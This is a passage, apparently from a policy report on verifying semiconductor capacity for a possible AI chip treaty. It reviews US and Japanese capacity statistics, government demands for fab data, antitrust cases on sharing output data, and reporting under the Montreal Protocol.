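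Counting particular machines would work better than counting dollars. The OECD notes that processes at 40nm and below depend on immersion lithography machines, which print patterns through a film of water. An inspector who knew how many of these machines a country had, and how fast they ran, could calculate an upper limit on its capacity for those processes. The limit would depend on how many times each wafer has to pass through the machines, which the fab's owner knows best.

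## Official surveys and government demands for fab data

Governments can order chipmakers to answer questions that SICAS and the database vendors could only ask, but they have used this power unevenly. US law requires firms to report their output and investment every year, but the regular US survey of factory capacity is voluntary. The US Commerce Department has demanded each fab's capacity in wafers under threat of prison, but only for a single study. Japan has long compelled firms to answer its production surveys, and it publishes the results as indices.

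### The American survey of factory capacity

Every quarter the US Census Bureau asks about 7,500 factories and publishers for the dollar value of their actual production, their full production, and their emergency production, which is what they could make in a national emergency. It also asks for their working hours and their reasons for running below capacity. Answering is voluntary, according to the Bureau's *Methodology*. The Bureau publishes results for 93 industry groups about 75 days after the quarter ends. Most of the groups are about as broad as "semiconductors and other electronic components".

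A plant's chance of selection rises with its sales, so a large fab is likely to be in the sample, but its owner can decline to respond. The Census Bureau calculates utilization from the plants that report both actual and full production, and makes no adjustment for the others. Suppose an industry consists of three fabs, all in the sample with equal weight. The largest makes $95 million worth of chips and could make $100 million. The second makes $35 million and could make $50 million, and the third makes $10 million and could make $20 million. True utilization is 82 percent, but if the largest fab doesn't respond, the published rate is 64 percent.

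The survey's response rate is typically 40 to 45 percent, and the plants that respond account for about the same share of the sample's shipments. In an earlier description of the survey, from around 2009, the Census Bureau put the response at about 65 percent. The drop is large, though the two figures may not use quite the same formula.

SICAS closed when its members still owned about 57 percent of world capacity, by McClean's estimate, while the Census Bureau continues to publish its survey with a lower response rate. SICAS's figure is a share of world capacity and the Bureau's is a share of a sample, so the two are not directly comparable. The Bureau also does not depend on members who can leave. A plant that ignores the survey in March gets an email reminder, a follow-up letter, an automated phone call and a final email, and then a new letter in June.

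Analysts at the Census Bureau look for outliers and sudden changes, and contact plants about them. In the fourth quarter, they compare their results with the Federal Reserve's utilization rates. The comparison can catch mistakes, but it is a weak test of accuracy because the Federal Reserve derives most of its manufacturing rates from the same survey. The survey's methodology describes no inspections.

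The survey has depended more on its sponsors than on its respondents. The Defense Department helped pay for an annual version until it withdrew in 2007. The Federal Reserve then took over the full cost and had the survey run quarterly, and the Census Bureau dropped the question about emergency production. The Defense Department became interested again in 2009, and the question is back on the form. The question is unusual, and SICAS published no figure for how much more its members could have made under government orders.

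### Turning the answers into an index of chip capacity

The Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* defines capacity as the greatest output a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs. To estimate it for an industry, the Federal Reserve starts with an index of the industry's output and divides it by the utilization rate from the survey:

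capacity index = output index ÷ utilization rate

With output at 100 and utilization at 80 percent, capacity is 125. If plants were actually running at 75 percent, capacity would be 133, so a 5-point error in the survey changes the capacity estimate by almost 7 percent. The Federal Reserve then smooths these first estimates by fitting them to data on the industry's capital stock and its age. Its monthly utilization rate is output divided by the resulting capacity index, so it largely matches what the plants reported.

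The Federal Reserve doesn't need this indirect approach for some industries. Its *Industrial Production Source and Description Tables* list tons of steel, cement and paper, supplied by trade associations and government agencies. For semiconductors, the tables list only the Census survey. SICAS's wafer counts couldn't have filled the gap, because its members reported worldwide figures that didn't separate out their American plants.

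The output index also measures the dollar value of production divided by a price index, rather than the number of wafers. The Federal Reserve compiles the price index for semiconductors itself. If chips become twice as powerful and sell for the same price, a price index that adjusts for quality falls by half. Measured output then doubles, even if the fab starts the same number of wafers as before.

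Estimates of real output can depend heavily on the price index, as an example from a neighboring industry shows. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2015), the notes to that year's annual revision, describes a new price index for computer storage equipment, based partly on revenue per terabyte. The new index fell by almost 23 percent a year between 2002 and 2014, while the old one fell by about 7 percent, so the same sales implied much faster growth in real output under the new index.

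The Federal Reserve's monthly *Industrial Capacity* table shows capacity for semiconductors and other electronic components rising about 6,900-fold from January 1972 to February 2026. The index is reasonable for studying economic growth but does not help count wafers, and it can even move in the opposite direction from wafer capacity. Between the second quarters of 2008 and 2009, the capacity of SICAS members shrank by 12.6 percent while the Federal Reserve index rose by 5.5 percent. Part of the difference is geographical, because the index covers all plants in the United States, whoever owns them, and none abroad. But an owner who closes an old 200mm line and keeps a modern 300mm one can also lose many wafers and little measured output.

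### How far the American figures move

An older *Industrial Capacity* table from the Federal Reserve, for "semiconductors and related equipment", stops in the second quarter of 2015. This was probably due to a change in industry codes rather than another loss of chip data. Six days after the table's last update, the Federal Reserve moved its statistics to new codes that merged many categories. The index for semiconductors and other electronic components continued, and it seems to cover nearly the same plants.

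The discontinued table is still useful because it preserves what the Federal Reserve thought at the time. The changes below come from quarterly averages.

| Period | Change in capacity, as published in July 2015 | Change in capacity, as published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2Q 2008 to 2Q 2009 | +8.9% | +5.5% |
| 1Q 2011 to 1Q 2014 | +67.8% | +77.6% |
| 1Q 2014 to 2Q 2015 | +16.2% | −1.0% |

In mid-2015, American capacity appeared to have grown by a sixth in five quarters, but later figures showed no growth over the same period. A small difference in coverage between the tables is unlikely to explain a gap that size. The Federal Reserve warns in its methodology that estimates for the current year are largely extrapolations, and its 2015 revision lowered both semiconductor output and the capacity of high-technology industries after better data became available. By comparison, when SICAS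 revised its growth rates for 2007, it changed them by 0.3 of a percentage point.

Recent figures deserve the same caution. The March 2026 table shows capacity growing by 20 percent in the year to February 2026. The latest plant survey behind it, which the Federal Reserve added in its November 2025 revision, covered the fourth quarter of 2024. Fast growth is plausible because large new fabs were under construction in the United States, but nobody had yet checked the 20 percent figure against the plants' own reports.

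The published group also covers more than chips. Semiconductors make up about 59 percent of its value added by the Federal Reserve's weights, and the rest is circuit boards, connectors and similar parts. The auxiliary data include a separate series for semiconductors. Within that category, the Federal Reserve keeps two more series, one for microprocessors and one for all other chips. Gilbert and Bayard (2005) announced this split in *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* and stated that neither part would be published.

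They gave no reason. Confidentiality is an obvious guess, because an index of American microprocessor capacity would have mostly reflected Intel's capacity. But the Federal Reserve also keeps its capacity series for paper mills and pulp mills unpublished, so it may just have wanted to limit the number of tables.

Jewell, who used the American utilization rate in trying to rebuild the SICAS series, noted that the names and number of participating companies are not available. This protects the companies, but it would also hide a departure, whereas users of the SICAS figures could see from its membership list that TSMC had left. If Intel stopped answering the Census survey, the rate for the whole American industry could shift by several points, and outsiders could not tell why.

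### Suppression in practice

Before publishing a table, the Census Bureau looks for figures that would let a reader estimate one plant's or one firm's data too closely. It replaces each of these with a symbol, usually a "D", and often has to remove other figures to keep the first ones hidden. Suppose a table gives chip output as $100 million, of which processors are $60 million, memory $25 million and sensors $15 million, and a single firm makes all the processors. Removing only the processor figure would not hide it, because readers could subtract the other two from the total. The Bureau has to remove a second figure, perhaps the one for sensors, even if dozens of firms make sensors. Readers can then work out only that processors and sensors together come to $75 million.

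Statistical agencies sometimes withhold estimates even when firms have to supply the data. The Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which replaced seven older business surveys, is compulsory. Yet the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau suppressed a larger share of its manufacturing estimates for 2023 than had been usual in the older manufacturing survey. According to the report, the Bureau may suppress a figure because it would disclose an individual company's data or because it doesn't meet the Bureau's quality standards.

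The Federal Reserve doesn't say how many estimates are missing for each reason or name the industries, so it's unclear whether semiconductors are among them. Fewer estimates were missing in the 2024 results. Industries rarely become much less concentrated in a year, so this suggests that much of the problem in 2023 was poor data from a new survey, although the Census Bureau may also have found ways to protect firms while removing fewer figures.

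The Federal Reserve estimated the missing values from whatever data were available. Although it is a public institution that pays for another Census Bureau survey, it was in much the same position as any other reader. Firms were legally required to report the figures to the bureau, but confidentiality rules prevented the bureau from sharing some of them. A state that wanted to use its statistical office's returns for a treaty declaration would face the same obstacle unless it changed the law or collected the data separately.

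The new survey also omits some questions, including detailed ones about equipment spending. This matters for measuring capacity because the Federal Reserve's model uses investment data to estimate how much machinery an industry has.

Such changes affect the headline figures. Until November 2025, the Federal Reserve estimated that utilization across all American industry was 77.2 percent in the fourth quarter of 2024. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2025) lowered this to 75.5 percent after the results of a full economic census came in, and the 2026 revision raised it to about 76.5 percent. Economists would consider these errors modest, but errors for a single industry can be much larger, as they were in the chip figures for 2014 and 2015.

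### Japan's statutory statistics

On February 14, 2012, two weeks before the last SICAS figures came out, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published its production, capacity and operating-ratio indices for December 2011. METI's *Indices of Industrial Production (Revised Report)* (2012) describes them as "fundamental statistics" under the Statistics Act. Unlike SICAS, the act requires firms surveyed for such statistics both to respond and to answer truthfully, and it provides for fines of up to 500,000 yen if they refuse or lie.

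The December report put the capacity of Japanese manufacturing at 108.8 and the operating ratio at 89.4, both on a scale where 2005 is 100. The operating ratio means that factories were running at 89.4 percent of their 2005 utilization rate, not at 89.4 percent of their capacity. To work out the actual level of utilization, a reader would need to know the 2005 level.

METI collects detailed data on chips. The report lists MOS memory and MOS logic chips among the products that contributed to a 7.0 percent rise in the output of electronic parts and devices that month. Output was still 15.0 percent lower than a year earlier.

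The Japanese figures are monthly, so they can show sudden drops that quarterly averages obscure. After the earthquake of March 2011, Japanese industrial production fell by 15.5 percent in one month. Averaged over the first quarter, the reporting period SICAS used, the drop was 2.0 percent.

The law protects the index as a whole, but officials still decide which surveys to run, and not every survey has continued. The same report lists nine food products, from canned seafood to frozen meals, for which METI had been using estimates since February 2011 because the underlying survey had ended.

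Japan had also collected chip data for a more contentious purpose. Under the US-Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986, METI's predecessor, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), monitored individual firms' costs and export prices to keep them from selling chips abroad below cost. It also issued quarterly forecasts of supply and demand, and in 1987 it pressed firms to make fewer memory chips. That April the United States put tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, partly because it believed that Japanese firms were still selling too cheaply in other countries. The European Community objected to the monitoring itself, and in 1988 a panel under the GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, found that the system as a whole illegally restricted exports. This is an awkward precedent for wafer declarations, because the United States still preferred its own evidence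 about prices even though Japan had firm-level data and a ministry with great influence over the industry.

### Demands for data on individual fabs

Official statistics give totals, but during the chip shortage of 2021 the US government wanted details of particular supply chains. In September the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers to submit, by November 8, information on production, inventories, orders and delivery times. Answering was voluntary, though Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had other tools if firms didn't cooperate. TSMC responded but said it had disclosed no information about specific customers, and Samsung also withheld customer details.

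The department received more than 150 responses and published a summary in January 2022. Buyers' median stock of the chips in shortest supply had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5 days in 2021, and fabs were running at more than 90 percent of capacity. The inventory figure was new and alarming, but SICAS used to publish utilization figures like this one every quarter. The US government had needed four months to obtain it and had to make a threat to do so.

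The Commerce Department later used its compulsory powers to survey the US microelectronics industry for the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* by its Bureau of Industry and Security. A firm that fails to respond can be fined up to $10,000, and the people responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year. The threat of prison is probably the stronger incentive to respond, since the maximum fine is less than half of what WSTS charges its biggest members each year.

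The form asks for every facility that the firm has operated since 2017, in the United States or abroad, including those that are idle, closed or only planned. For each fab the firm enters:

- its capacity in 2022
- the capacity it would have had in 2022 if the firm could have changed it at no cost and without delay
- the capacity expected in 2027

The default unit is 200mm-equivalent wafer starts per week, the same unit SICAS used. But this form has a row for each plant, with its city and country. The bureau estimated that the whole questionnaire, which also covers suppliers, finances, employment and many other topics, would take an average of 14 hours to complete.

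Even so, the form would not give a treaty body the figures it most needs, which are utilization and capacity at each node. The section on facilities covers capacity but not actual wafer starts, so it can't be used to calculate utilization. It does cover each facility's electricity use, which might expose a false claim that a fab was idle. The questions about nodes are in a different section and refer to product types, not plants. If a firm made logic chips at nodes from 5nm to 28nm in two fabs, with capacity for 20,000 and 10,000 wafers a week, the government would learn the range of nodes, the main node and the size of each fab, but not how many of the 30,000 wafers could be 5nm.

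The Bureau of Industry and Security may share firms' answers outside the government only as totals. The law forbids publishing or disclosing individual answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. This protection presumably makes firms more willing to answer frankly, but it would also make it hard to give these answers to a foreign government under a treaty. Doing so would require either such a determination or a new law.

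The European Union's Chips Act, as adopted in 2023, gives the European Commission similar powers, but the Commission can require firms to report their production capacity only after the member states have activated a formal crisis stage. A firm that deliberately withholds the information or gives false answers then risks a fine of up to €300,000. Before the crisis stage, the Commission relies mainly on what firms volunteer. This spares firms routine reporting, but the Commission may enter a crisis without a baseline for judging how capacity has changed.

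The OECD cannot compel anyone to report data, so it has worked on definitions. In 2024 it published a taxonomy of chips and fabs that governments could use to collect comparable data. Common categories would remove some of the discrepancies between sources, such as differences in whether a total includes discretes, but governments would still have to collect the data.

### What a legal duty adds

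The clearest benefit of compulsion is that it stops firms from following a rival out of a program, as UMC followed TSMC out of SICAS. Compulsion also lets officials ask about individual fabs, because they don't have to persuade firms that reporting is worthwhile.

The American capacity index has run since 1972, throughout the life of SICAS and well beyond it, even though plants are free to ignore the survey behind it. It lasted because it had public money and a permanent office to send out each round of the survey. The compulsory questionnaire collected better data on wafers, but only for one year. A treaty would need both a legal duty to respond and a permanent office to collect the data.

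Neither the surveys nor the government demands give much assurance that the answers are true. A statistical office mostly compares a firm's return with its earlier ones. It has had little reason to check further, because a firm gains almost nothing by distorting a national average. A cap on production would give firms a reason to misreport, and their own governments might prefer not to detect it.

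Official surveys are also limited in their coverage of foreign plants. The American index covers only domestic plants, and although the Commerce Department's form asks about fabs abroad, the department has little power to compel an answer from a company with no American business. Each government can compel only the firms within its jurisdiction, so a world total would require many governments to collect data using the same definitions, and some of them would rather not share the results.

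## Competition cases on exchanging capacity data

Chipmakers can face problems under competition law when they share production figures with each other, but seldom when they give them to a government. Courts and competition agencies have dealt with exchanges between rivals in other industries for a century, and their records show what rivals do with the figures.

### How output data can support a cartel

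In a market with few sellers, all would earn more if they all produced less, but each would earn most by running its own plants full while the others held back. A joint cut therefore lasts only if the firms can catch anyone who breaks it. This is true of both explicit cartels and tacit collusion, in which firms hold back without an agreement.

Suppose five chipmakers could each start 20,000 wafers a week but hold themselves to 16,000, and one of them goes back to 20,000. If an aggregator publishes each firm's figure, the other four can identify the cheater and punish it, for instance by offering its largest customers lower prices. If they see only the total rise from 80,000 to 84,000, they know that somebody has cheated but can respond only with a general price war that hurts all five. Older figures also make cheating more profitable by delaying the response. If cheating earns a firm $10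 million a month until the others find out, and their response costs it $30 million, the firm comes out ahead if they find out after five months but not if they find out after one.

The US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in a case against the meat-industry data firm Agri Stats, adds that an exchange is riskier when rivals trust the figures, for example because a third party audits them. By this reasoning, the lack of any known audit at SICAS made its exchange less risky. Thorough checks of every return would have made the program more useful to outsiders, but they would also have given the department more reason to object.

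### Lumber and tractors

In *American Column and Lumber* (1921), the US Supreme Court struck down an information exchange among 365 hardwood producers that made about a third of the country's supply. They reported sales and shipments daily and production and stocks monthly, and their association sent each of them the others' figures with names attached. Its statistician also wrote letters warning against overproduction, and members discussed future output at regular meetings.

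Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court allowed a data exchange among 22 flooring makers with about 70 percent of their market. They pooled average costs, past sales and stocks, but the association had stopped identifying individual members' figures, outsiders could get the statistics, and the Court found no agreement on prices or output. The lawful exchange involved a much more concentrated group of firms than the unlawful one, so the outcomes depended on how the firms exchanged data and what they did with it.

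European law later put more weight on concentration. In 1992 the European Commission prohibited the UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange, whose eight members sold about 88 percent of the tractors in Britain. Members could see each other's recent sales by model and by area, down to the territories of individual dealers. The Commission objected that in such a concentrated market the data let the large firms spot any rival's move, including a newcomer's, and respond before it could gain much market share. It did not accuse the members of running a cartel, and they exchanged no prices. The European courts upheld the decision in 1994 and 1998. The Commission was less concerned about industry totals, or about individual figures more than a year old.

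### Capacity data in the LCD cartel

The case closest to chipmaking concerns liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels, which are built in layers on glass much as chips are on silicon. The European Commission, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, found that between 2001 and 2006 six Korean and Taiwanese makers agreed on prices and exchanged information on production planning and capacity utilization. They met about 60 times, mostly in hotels in Taiwan.

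The EU General Court's *InnoLux v Commission* (2014) describes some of what the panel cartel's members discussed. In November 2005 the firm that later became InnoLux presented its sales volumes and production capacities to the others. According to a report of the meeting, it was using almost 100 percent of its capacity on certain lines for television panels. At a meeting in 2003, a participant explained that if customers for monitors and notebooks cut their orders, capacity would shift to televisions. Members made such shifts several times, and the court concluded that they were trying to hold prices at the agreed levels or at least limit the falls. Many fabs can also switch between types of chip, so data on utilization by product would be useful to a chip cartel for the same reason.

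In December 2010 the Commission fined the group about €649 million in total. Samsung paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. InnoLux's share was €300 million, which the General Court reduced to €288 million. The members also fixed prices face to face, so we can't tell from the case how much harm exchanging capacity data would have done alone.

### Agri Stats

Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, ran something much closer to a reporting pool. According to the government's complaint in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the company downloaded data directly from the accounts of competing chicken, pork and turkey processors, audited the data, and sent back reports on individual plants. Some data were less than a week old. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel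 Case* puts the participants' share of US sales at more than 90 percent for chicken, 80 percent for pork and 90 percent for turkey.

The complaint gives an unusually direct example of a firm using output data to decide its own production. In 2009 the chief executive of the chicken producer Sanderson Farms told investors that it made no sense to increase output, because information from Agri Stats showed that "nobody's going to ramp up." Processors also tracked which companies were reporting. To persuade Tyson to report data from all its pork plants, Agri Stats promised to bring in JBS and Hormel. When Seaboard left the pork reports for a time in 2017, an executive at Smithfield asked when it would return. The processors wanted access to their rivals' data, unlike UMC, which had worried about revealing its own.

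The government's economist, Marc Rysman, estimated how Agri Stats' reports affected prices. Agri Stats paused its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. After allowing for other influences, Rysman found that pork prices then fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent after Agri Stats introduced a bacon report and fell by about 8.6 percent after it ended the report. The bacon result is more persuasive because prices moved in both directions, whereas the 2019 pause came just before the pandemic disrupted meat markets. Rysman was working for one side, though, and no trial tested the estimates. They also measure the effect of the whole service, which included detailed sales prices and advice on raising them, so they are weak evidence about the effect of sharing output data alone.

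In February 2026, a judge refused to end the Justice Department's case against Agri Stats before trial (Koenig, 2026, *Agri Stats To Face DOJ In May Info-Sharing Antitrust Trial*). The department announced a settlement on May 7, less than two weeks before the trial was due to begin. Agri Stats had to start complying that month, but the settlement still needed a judge's final approval after a period for public comment. The settlement bars Agri Stats from sharing sales reports and nearly all data on the output of individual firms or plants. Agri Stats may still report industry averages, but not the names or number of the participants, whereas SICAS published its membership list.

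No court ruled in the government's case on whether Agri Stats had broken the law. Agri Stats's president, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), credited the company with making the chicken industry more efficient. In September a judge gave final approval to a separate settlement with pork buyers, which also requires Agri Stats to change its conduct (Vickers, 2026, *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers’ US pork price-fixing claims*).

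The settlement also removes some of the incentives that kept processors in the pool. Agri Stats had required processors to report all their plants to get the results, and had refused to sell those results to restaurants, grocers or farmers. The Justice Department objected that this members-only rule gave processors an unfair advantage in bargaining with buyers. Agri Stats now has to sell most of its reports to any interested buyer in the United States, and can't require buyers outside the meat processing industry to contribute data. The law is thus pushing pools toward the open publication that SICAS practiced, which gives firms less reason to take part.

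### A lawful exchange among carmakers

For decades, American carmakers announced their monthly production plans in the trade press up to six months ahead. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, compared these announcements with the firms' later revisions and actual production between 1965 and 1995. They found that the plans were informative, and that when one firm announced higher production than expected, its rivals tended to raise their own plans and then build more cars.

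In the simplest models of competition over quantity, a firm that learns its rival is about to expand should cut back. The carmakers expanded instead, which suggests that they took a rival's plan mainly as information about demand. This is a more innocent use of production data than policing a cartel, and chipmakers could have used SICAS's wafer starts in the same way. But the finding doesn't rule out harm, because firms that match each other's increases may also match each other's cuts, and the study did not establish whether car buyers paid more or less as a result.

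### The numerical tests applied to SICAS

From 1993, American firms had a rule of thumb for exchanges like these. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued policy statements for health care. Steptoe's *The DOJ Withdraws Three Outdated Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* describes the "safety zone" they included for surveys of prices and wages. A survey qualified if a third party ran it, at least five firms contributed to each figure, no firm accounted for more than 25 percent of a figure, and the data were more than three months old. Lawyers in other industries used the same limits.

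The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them "overly permissive" on information sharing, according to American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*. The FTC later withdrew them too. No new safety zone replaced them. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked the public for ideas about new guidelines but had not yet released a draft, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The Agri Stats settlement is now the best guide to what the department will accept, although it binds only Agri Stats.

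| Rule | Minimum contributors | Largest share for one firm | Minimum age of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US safety zone, 1993 to 2023 | 5 | 25% | More than 3 months |
| Agri Stats settlement, for figures covering at least half of a meat's sales | 3 | 70% | 45 days on average; 90 days from any production decision |
| Agri Stats settlement, for new price categories at its subsidiary | 5 | 50% | None specified |
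| EU guidelines, 2023 | No fixed number | No fixed share | Decided case by case |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) leave more to judgment. They generally treat capacity and production as commercially sensitive, according to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023). They also take into account the level of detail, the age of the data and the nature of the market. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* notes that in past cases the Commission has treated exchanges of current and future production capacities as restrictions "by object", which are unlawful even without proof of their effects. But the guidelines also allow data pools in which each member sees only its own data and the combined figures, the arrangement SICAS used.

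The limits of the American safety zone are a convenient way to judge how exposed TSMC and UMC were, although SICAS never needed the zone and an exchange outside it was not automatically illegal. Silicon Semiconductor's *Semiconductor Foundry Market Grew Just 5.1 Percent in 2011* gives TSMC 47.1 percent of the world's foundry revenue in 2010 and UMC 13.5 percent. TSMC's share of wafers could have been smaller, but for it to be as low as 25 percent, TSMC would have had to charge about 2.7 times the other foundries' average price per wafer. The SICAS foundry line therefore almost certainly failed the 25 percent test while TSMC was still a member.

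If UMC had stayed after TSMC left, its share of the remaining revenue would have been

13.5 ÷ (100 − 47.1) ≈ 25.5 percent

This is just over the limit, and it assumes that every other foundry belonged to SICAS. If TSMC and UMC had made up 80 percent of the SICAS foundry line, split in proportion to their revenue, UMC would have had about 47 percent of the line without TSMC. UMC's phrase "a data pool of one" was an exaggeration on either assumption, but a lawyer applying the old rule would have had grounds to object to the category. Once UMC had left too, any member with a tenth of the world's foundry revenue would have accounted for at least a quarter of the line.

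Under the looser 70 percent limit in the Agri Stats settlement, UMC would have passed at either 25 or 47 percent, as long as at least two other members made foundry wafers. The number that did is unknown. SICAS published its data about two months after each quarter, when the newest figures on wafer starts were two months old and the oldest were five. About a third of the data were too recent for the safety zone, but their average age was well over 45 days.

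### Whether the law drove chipmakers out

Semiconductor data-sharing programs take competition law into account. The Japan council of the WSTS sales-data program (WSTS日本協議会) explains that members prepare market forecasts together twice a year but may not discuss future prices or the balance of supply and demand, because doing so would violate antitrust law. The ban covers much of what a chipmaker would want to know before building a fab.

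No published source says that competition law drove any chipmaker out of a pool. TSMC, UMC, Intel and AMD did not mention it in the explanations they gave EE Times, and McClean did not mention it in his guess about the two foundries. The timing suggests a possible link, though. The Commission fined the LCD makers, four of them Taiwanese, a few months before the three Taiwanese chipmakers disappeared from SICAS's list. It had also fined Nanya itself in May 2010 for its part in a memory chip cartel. Legal caution would also fit TSMC's behavior, since telling investors its own utilization carries less legal risk than joining an exchange with rivals. But this evidence is only circumstantial, and the reasons the firms gave are enough to explain most of what they did.

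### Reporting to a public authority

The legal concern is what rivals learn, so it mostly disappears if only a government sees the figures. In the tractor case, the members' data came from registration forms filed with the British transport ministry. The Commission objected to competing manufacturers receiving the detailed figures, but not to the ministry collecting the forms.

An authority can create the same problem by publishing too much. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority, hoping to help buyers, began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year. They argued that publication had made it easier for the firms to avoid undercutting each other, and that neither higher costs nor stronger demand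 explained the rise. The study concerns prices rather than capacity, but it shows that official data can do harm even if the firms never organize an exchange themselves.

A similar risk could arise with wafers, because a national total can amount to one firm's figure. Taiwan's capacity at the newest nodes is essentially TSMC's. If an authority published such totals every quarter, Samsung and Intel would learn more about TSMC than they ever learned from SICAS. The risk would remain even if only governments saw the totals, because some governments own shares in chipmakers or subsidize them heavily, and an official might pass the figures on. The authority could reduce the risk by publishing later, or by publishing only world totals, and would still receive the detailed returns.

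A treaty that capped AI chip output would also impose the kind of cut that competition law forbids firms to arrange among themselves. Competition law generally excuses conduct that a government compels, so a chipmaker would probably not be liable for obeying the cap. That protection would not cover a chipmaker that used the declared figures to agree with its rivals on a further cut.

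## Production declarations under existing treaties

Governments already report on private industry under several treaties. The closest parallel to SICAS is the reporting on fluorocarbons, the gases that industry used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. For years, a voluntary data pool and a treaty with compulsory reporting collected figures on the same chemicals. Two arms-control treaties also cover private industry. The one for chemical plants has inspectors, but the one for biological facilities does not.

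### The fluorocarbon pool

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorine from fluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer. To test this, they needed to know how much gas was escaping, which depended on how much the industry made. *HFCs and PFCs* (Campbell, Shende and colleagues, 2005) dates the industry's voluntary survey to 1976. Each firm sent its production and sales figures to an independent accountant, who added them up.

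The accountants published the members' names but only their combined output, as SICAS later did. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 firms, one of which had already stopped production. The accountants wrote that they had not tried to verify the returns. They left out gas that firms used up in making other chemicals, since it would not reach the air.

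Unlike SICAS, the survey published an estimate of its own error. Each firm estimated how far off its figures might be, and the accountants combined these estimates by the formula

combined error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

If ten firms might each be off by 10 tonnes, the total might be off by about 32 tonnes, not 100, because some errors would cancel out. The combined error for all the CFC-11 that members had made since 1931 came to 1.2 percent. But the formula assumes that firms' errors are independent, and it would not reveal a shared bias or a false return.

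The larger uncertainty was about production by firms outside the pool. The Soviet Union had published figures for 1968 to 1975 showing growth of 18 percent a year, so the compilers assumed the same growth for every later year. They put the rest of Eastern Europe at 15 percent of the Soviet figure and China at zero. By 1981 these assumptions accounted for more than a fifth of estimated world production of CFC-12. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's earlier *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) had averaged members' guesses about those countries instead. The new method cut the estimate of those countries' CFC-11 production through 1980 from 484 million pounds to 253 million and raised the CFC-12 estimate from 789 million to 1,164 million.

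After governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the main producers set up the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), which took over the survey. AFEAS's *Production, sales and atmospheric release of fluorocarbons through 1993* (1995) explains that the survey kept its original purpose of giving scientists data on releases. When three or fewer firms made a chemical, antitrust rules kept its production volume out of the published results. By the early 2000s this applied to most individual HFCs, a newer family of fluorocarbons without chlorine.

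AFEAS's coverage of production fell sharply. The table shows the decline using AFEAS's figures for its members and governments' treaty reports for countries whose producers did not join. Both sets of figures come from Campbell and colleagues, and production is in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | CFC-11, members | CFC-11, others | Members' share | HCFC-22, members | HCFC-22, others | Members' share |
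|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 302.5 | 39.3 | 89% | 219.5 | 36.6 | 86% |
| 1995 | 32.7 | 36.5 | 47% | 243.5 | 30.1 | 89% |
| 1999 | 12.9 | 33.4 | 28% | 252.4 | 86.0 | 75% |
| 2002 | 6.8 | 21.5 | 24% | 198.2 | 144.8 | 58% |

Coverage of the two chemicals fell for different reasons. Members' production of CFC-11 fell by 98 percent between 1989 and 2002 because the Protocol required rich countries to stop first. Outsiders' production also fell, but by less. Production of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, shifted to countries such as China, India and South Korea. It quadrupled outside the pool, while members' output fell by a tenth. SICAS's coverage also fell gradually before the Taiwanese firms left, but nobody had compulsory reports from which to measure the loss.

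AFEAS's published series seems to end with data for 2007. Shrinking coverage had probably made the survey less useful, and most legal production of CFCs, its original subject, had ended by then. The series does not seem to have ended because of a walkout like the one at SICAS.

### National reports under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol requires each state to report its production, imports and exports of every controlled substance. Governments collect the data from their own producers and traders. The reports are due within nine months of the end of the year they cover, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

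The published figures contain less detail than the returns. "Calculated production" is the amount a country makes minus what it destroys and what it uses as raw material for other chemicals. A country that makes 1,000 tonnes, uses 700 as raw material and destroys 400, some of it from old stocks, would report calculated production of −100 tonnes. The secretariat also combines related chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. With a weight of 1 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113, a published total of 90 could mean 90 tonnes of CFC-11, 50 tonnes of each, or many other mixtures.

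This gives some protection to a country with a single producer, though rivals could still learn the firm's approximate size. At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties went further and agreed that a state could mark its data as confidential, and that the secretariat would then combine them with other states' data before publishing. Another party may ask to see the confidential figures if it promises in writing not to disclose them. Campbell and colleagues describe national figures for individual chemicals as confidential, so the secretariat can examine a country's CFC-11 report but most outsiders cannot.

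In the Protocol's early years, its Implementation Committee, a group of ten states that reviews compliance, asked 16 governments to explain why they persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data with them or sent it shortly before the meeting. Reporting has since become nearly universal. At its July 2025 session, which the Ozone Secretariat (2025) described as the first two-day meeting in a decade, the committee still had to deal with provisional data and with requests to change the baselines that determine how much each country may produce.

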